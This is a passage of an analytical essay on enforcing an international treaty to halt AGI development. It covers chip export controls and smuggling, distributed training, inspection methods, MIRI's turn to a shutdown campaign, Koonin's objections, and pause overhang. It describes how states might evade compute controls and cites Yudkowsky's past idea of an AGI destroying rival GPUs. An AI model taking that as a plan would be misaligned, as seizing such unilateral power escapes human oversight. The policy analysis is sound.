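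Chinese developers could also avoid the controls without smuggling, by legally renting restricted chips in other countries (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to overseas data centres that serve companies from countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies with existing business have until 17 February 2027 to get licences.

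The United States has also loosened some of its controls. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began judging each application separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

A treaty would be easier to enforce than the American export controls in some ways and harder in others. China opposes the controls and has a strong reason to let smuggled chips in, but as a member of the treaty it would have a duty to find them. Buyers in most countries can also own these chips legally, so investigators have to prove where the chips went, whereas under the treaty an unregistered cluster would itself be an offence. However, export controls can succeed by making a rival's AI smaller and more expensive, even if hundreds of thousands of chips are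 smuggled, while a treaty against superintelligence could fail because of one cluster. Inspectors would also use sales records to find chips, and the chips already smuggled would be missing from those records.

### Training spread over many sites

A limit on the size of a cluster is less effective if people can train one model on many clusters at once. Large companies already do this with their own data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, a frontier model of 2023, across several data centres joined by its own fast network.

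Training over ordinary internet connections is harder because the chips have to exchange updates to the model continually. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model, INTELLECT-1, on machines in several countries. It had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so by the formula *C* = 6*ND* it took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That was roughly 1/350 of GPT-4's training compute and 1/8,000 of Grok 4's, though later projects may have come closer.

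For a treaty, a training run's distance from the legal compute limit matters more than its distance from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 was within a factor of about seventeen of the 10^24 FLOP limit, and was already large enough to need inspectors' approval. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a state breaking an agreement would probably spread its training across many sites to avoid notice. They therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for hidden buildings. The MIRI treaty would restrict research into distributed training for the same reason.

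### What inspectors could check today

Most of the simple methods for enforcing limits already work. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips, use cameras to check that none leave, and confirm that idle machines are switched off. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites. New chips should be easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. Scher puts the number producing the main processors at about three, though he calls this speculative. Interviews and whistleblower protection also need no new technology.

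It is harder to tell what a working chip is doing. A cluster that runs a model for customers mostly sends and receives text, while one helping to train a large model has to exchange far more data with other clusters. To prevent large training runs, inspectors could therefore limit a group of, say, 128 chips to a slow outside connection while allowing fast connections within the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The restriction would stop working if developers learned to train with much less communication.

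| What inspectors want to know | Possible now | Needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, cameras, sales records | Chips that can prove their own location |
| Whether chips are training a large model | On-site monitoring, slow outside connections | Rerunning a sample of the work in a data centre both sides trust |
| Whether a model is the one its developer declared | Limited tests | Chips secure enough to withstand the state that owns them |
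| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers | No dependable method yet |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they studied would first need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. The main hope is hardware that reports on its own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version secure against a capable government would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions would take months. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate.

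Giving inspectors physical access to data centres can expose sensitive information, and better technology may not remove that risk. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that records showing whether a data centre has obeyed a limit could also reveal how a country organises its military computing or how a company trains its models. As AI gets better at analysing such records, inspectors can detect more violations, but the inspected country has more to fear from sharing them. Daley thinks it is reasonable to monitor training compute in the near term but not permanently, because models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training.

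No amount of monitoring removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. The MIRI treaty allows twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, but the executive council has to approve each one unanimously. Since the council would begin with only the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, whistleblowers and the inspectors already stationed at declared sites.

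Even reliable detection might come too late. The treaty lets countries keep their large data centres to run existing AI. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, a training run there could pass the legal ceiling in under three hours and reach the size of Grok 4's in about two months, on the same assumptions as before. Daley cautions that discovering a run after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. Sanctions rarely change a government's policy in two months, and years of them did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Other countries would probably have to disable the site by force, which would be far more dangerous against a major power than against a small group with a rented warehouse.

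## Whether a few powerful developers would agree to stop

Inspections are no use if the governments and companies that could build AGI refuse to accept them. If AGI needed little compute, their wishes would hardly matter, because some small group would build it whatever the large developers decided. If it needs a giant cluster, the decision belongs to perhaps a dozen companies and the governments that can close their data centres. People can still be pessimistic about whether they would agree to stop. Yudkowsky is a useful test case, because he went from doubting that any law could delay AI for long to campaigning for a worldwide ban.

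### From technical rescue to a shutdown

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky still argued that people can't simply decide not to build it. He wrote that "GPUs are everywhere" and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. Weaker developers would follow, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's compute. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere.

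This argument holds even if only a few large developers could build AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example of a rival was Facebook's AI laboratory, a large, visible organisation whose leaders, he said, openly disdained talk of AGI safety. If six developers each have an independent 10% chance of building AGI, there is a 47% chance that at least one does.

His remedy in 2022 was still technical. Somebody would have to build an AGI that was safe enough to control and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example of what the AGI might do was to destroy all the world's GPUs, which he didn't recommend but thought was about as hard as whatever would be needed. So he already saw chips as essential to rival developers, but he looked to an AGI rather than governments to take them away.

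In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, so he didn't sign it and published his own plan in TIME. Under this plan, governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, ban large training runs indefinitely, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap training compute and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, members should be willing to destroy it in an air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

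In notes added two days later, he wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear-armed countries could impose the ban on those that refused. He accepted that most treaties bind only their members, and gave Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. His 2008 scheme for halting a technology had required unanimity. The coalition could work without unanimity only if anyone defying the ban needed computing clusters large enough to detect.

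Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan, and he still expected everyone to die. He felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, on first learning of the danger, said that maybe nobody should build AGI. He wrote that many researchers inside the industry expected a catastrophe but carried on because they believed others would continue without them.

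### The reasons MIRI gave

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the institute's change of strategy in January 2024. According to MIRI, it had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement would obviously be hard to pass and enforce. Bourgon said the strategy changed because MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because its efforts to persuade the public had gone moderately well.

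The public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had also begun to warn about extinction.

Bourgon mentioned the success of large models only as bad news. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, and it now seemed more plausible to them that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In 2008, by contrast, Yudkowsky had thought that only missing knowledge separated the world from danger. But Bourgon did not say that this change in view made a ban easier to enforce, or give the concentration of chip production as a reason for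 the new strategy.

In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI said it wanted major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. As a smaller first request, it asked governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on compute that could halt dangerous work if they later decided to. The plan therefore relied on large clusters being controllable, although MIRI's stated reasons for adopting it were public opinion and a loss of hope in the alternative. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan.

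A critic replying to the May strategy recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to build AGI and had repeatedly downplayed the importance of compute, and took this as a reason to distrust MIRI's other forecasts. The criticism about compute is largely fair, at least for the AI that companies have built so far. But a mistake about who would build AGI is weak evidence about whether the actual builders would agree to stop.

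By 2025 MIRI was campaigning for a ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by members of its technical governance team, compared several possible futures and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build an off switch and halt development. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the same year, and Soares argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*. The draft treaty followed in November. Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, but say the political will does not yet exist.

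### The case that only political will is missing

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes using human inspectors to monitor a slowdown, rather than waiting, as sceptics often say is necessary, for monitoring technology that a hostile government could not defeat. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies in each other's countries, with permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees, visit data centres and use AI agents to search the logs. Most of the necessary records already exist, because companies log their experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes.

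Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that nobody can check by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents work on AI research without supervision, or on which abilities developers add after the main training run. This would help with Scher's worry about how to find out whether anyone is using existing models to improve AI, but only at companies the inspectors knew about. To find hidden projects, the article suggests comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use. That might reveal a project with tens of thousands of chips, though smuggled chips would be missing from the sales records.

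The inspections would also expose each company's trade secrets to a rival power. The article argues that governments can already steal those secrets by hacking, bribing employees or tampering with equipment. If so, inspections would harm the companies less than they fear. But such theft also makes restraint harder, because any group that obtains the methods then needs only the compute to build AGI.

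The article's main precedent is nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads, even while the Soviet Union was collapsing. But those agreements left each country with enough weapons to deter the other. An agreement not to build AGI would require both to give it up entirely, and if one cheated, the other could not be sure of catching up.

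Some of the people who would have to stop now say they want the option. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI research, meaning research done by AI systems themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have all suggested they would support managing the pace of development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer.

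None of them promised to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees asked only for groundwork for a later intervention. IFP's own version of pacing would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and give companies that crossed one incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or new applications. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. A company could support the policy and still intend to build AGI.

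Governments would also have to agree on terms. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its central proposal is a "verified slowdown", which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as several companies in several countries scaling up slowly. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification does not settle who keeps the lead. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably find unacceptable, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

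Neither the Chinese nor the American government has offered to stop. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for a global framework and better measures against loss of control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The American Treasury secretary said talks with China would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue*.

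### Why a few developers might still race

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks a comprehensive treaty is futile. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he gives three reasons, which he calls the problems of verification, self-interest and beneficial applications.

The verification problem he describes resembles the argument from before 2020. He writes that researchers publish the knowledge, companies sell the compute, and a would-be builder needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". A bedroom or a bunker, he says, can serve as a laboratory. He ranks AI as the hardest to detect, beyond biological weapons, because governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA but, in his view, AI has no similar chokepoint.

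This is wrong for the largest models of 2026. Nobody can pay for 49,000 H100s with a credit card, and one Taiwanese company makes almost all leading AI chips. Koonin is right that a data centre training a language model can look like one forecasting the weather, but the company renting out the chips knows who is paying for them. His description fits people who run open-weight models much better, and it could later fit AGI if better methods reduce the compute AGI needs far enough.

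Koonin's point about self-interest doesn't depend on cheap compute. He argues that countries sign agreements and then abandon them when the costs become visible, as many did with limits on greenhouse gases. AI also brings military power, so a country that held back while its rivals continued would be less safe as well as poorer. Democracies would obey a treaty openly, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret. The more decisive AI became in war, the more a country would gain by breaking the agreement. Koonin concedes that sustained pressure from the United States and its allies slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

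How strong this objection is depends on how dangerous governments think AGI is. Suppose two states could build it. Let *B* be the benefit to a state of building it alone and safely, *H* the harm to that state from a catastrophe, and *q* the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. If its rival holds back, a state that builds can expect

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*

and a state that also holds back gets zero. Cheating therefore pays only if *q* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, cheating pays when the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Having few competitors can make the prize larger, because the winner shares it with fewer others. If *B* were three times as large, cheating would pay at any chance below 25%.

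A state that expects its rival to build AGI faces most of the danger even if it holds back, and holding back also means losing the race. It might therefore build AGI even if it put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Inspections could prevent such a race by showing each government that the other was complying with an agreement to stop. They would help much less if both governments thought the danger was small, because both would then want to cheat.

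Much of the disagreement between Koonin and Yudkowsky is over *q*. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that AGI "can have no true owner", which means that no country could win by building it. Koonin takes the risks seriously but treats leadership in AI as an advantage he wants the United States to keep. A government that recognized the power of AGI before it accepted the danger would have more reason to race than one that ignored AGI. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a forum post about slowing AI, makes a similar argument about governments that are only moderately aware of the stakes.

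The last problem Koonin raises is that AI is useful. A country that gives up better AI also gives up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, whereas giving up nuclear weapons means losing little else. Doctors, farmers and software developers would be among those opposing restraint, and he doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely. The MIRI treaty would reduce the loss, since it lets people keep using existing models and allows some exceptions. But each year of restraint would probably increase both the benefits people were giving up and the pressure to end it.

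Koonin recommends narrow agreements, rather than a general treaty, on uses such as designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, who also writes for the Hoover Institution, drew a very different conclusion from the history of the nuclear arms race. Ferguson wants a rapid détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control.

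### What builds up during a pause

Even if the main developers agreed to pause, some people think AI could be more dangerous when the pause ended. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (Heninger, 2023) describes the worry. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI abilities for five years. Chips keep improving in the meantime, so when the ban is lifted, developers can immediately train models with far more compute than before. AI then improves extremely fast, or in one jump, until it is back on its earlier trend. Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found no examples, though governments have rarely paused a technology in this way.

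The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI progress needs. Companies would invest less in chips and research, and fewer people would enter the field, so progress would not quickly return to its old trend. The post adds that a rebound would harm safety work only if it left researchers less time to study powerful models than they would have had without a pause.

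One commenter there calculated how large the jump might be after three years, assuming that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing, that better methods would add another factor of 64, and that developers would double their spending each year. The table compares this with the slower rates used earlier, where the price of compute halves every two years and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The last column shows the case without a pause, in which spending on the largest runs continues to grow 3.5-fold a year.

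| Growth over three years | Commenter's figures | Slower rates, with a pause | Slower rates, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Better methods | 64 | 27 | 27 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 8 | 43 |
| Combined | about 32,000 | about 600 | about 3,300 |

The commenter's total is probably much too high, since it is about ten times what three years without a pause would produce at the slower rates. At those rates, AI would still be behind where it would have been without the pause, but a 600-fold increase over a few months could be harder to manage than a 3,300-fold increase over three years.

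AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes large training runs after a pause. In one, the developer catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old speed from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays it by three years. The reality is probably somewhere in between. If developers can catch up more, a pause delays AI less, but a leading company also loses less by pausing, which might make it more willing to agree.

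How much hardware and research progress builds up during a pause also depends on what governments pause. If they limited only the largest training runs, people would keep buying chips for games and for running existing models, and researchers would keep improving methods on smaller models. Another commenter pointed out that new companies could also use the time to catch up with the leaders, so more developers might be ready to race when the pause ended.

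A limit on chip production would stop most of the hardware build-up. In the table, computing per dollar would hardly rise, and higher spending could not produce new chips. One participant in the discussion favoured delaying new chip factories, arguing that a five-year delay in opening a large factory is much harder to make up than time lost on software. The factor of 27 from better methods would remain unless governments restricted research too. The existing chips would also remain, and a developer could gather them for a single run much larger than any before the pause.

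Limiting chips would also make a pause more expensive, because people need chips to run the AI they already use. IFP's proposal would avoid that cost by moving compute from risky research to new applications. But that shift would keep demand for chips high and leave more of them available for training if the agreement broke down.
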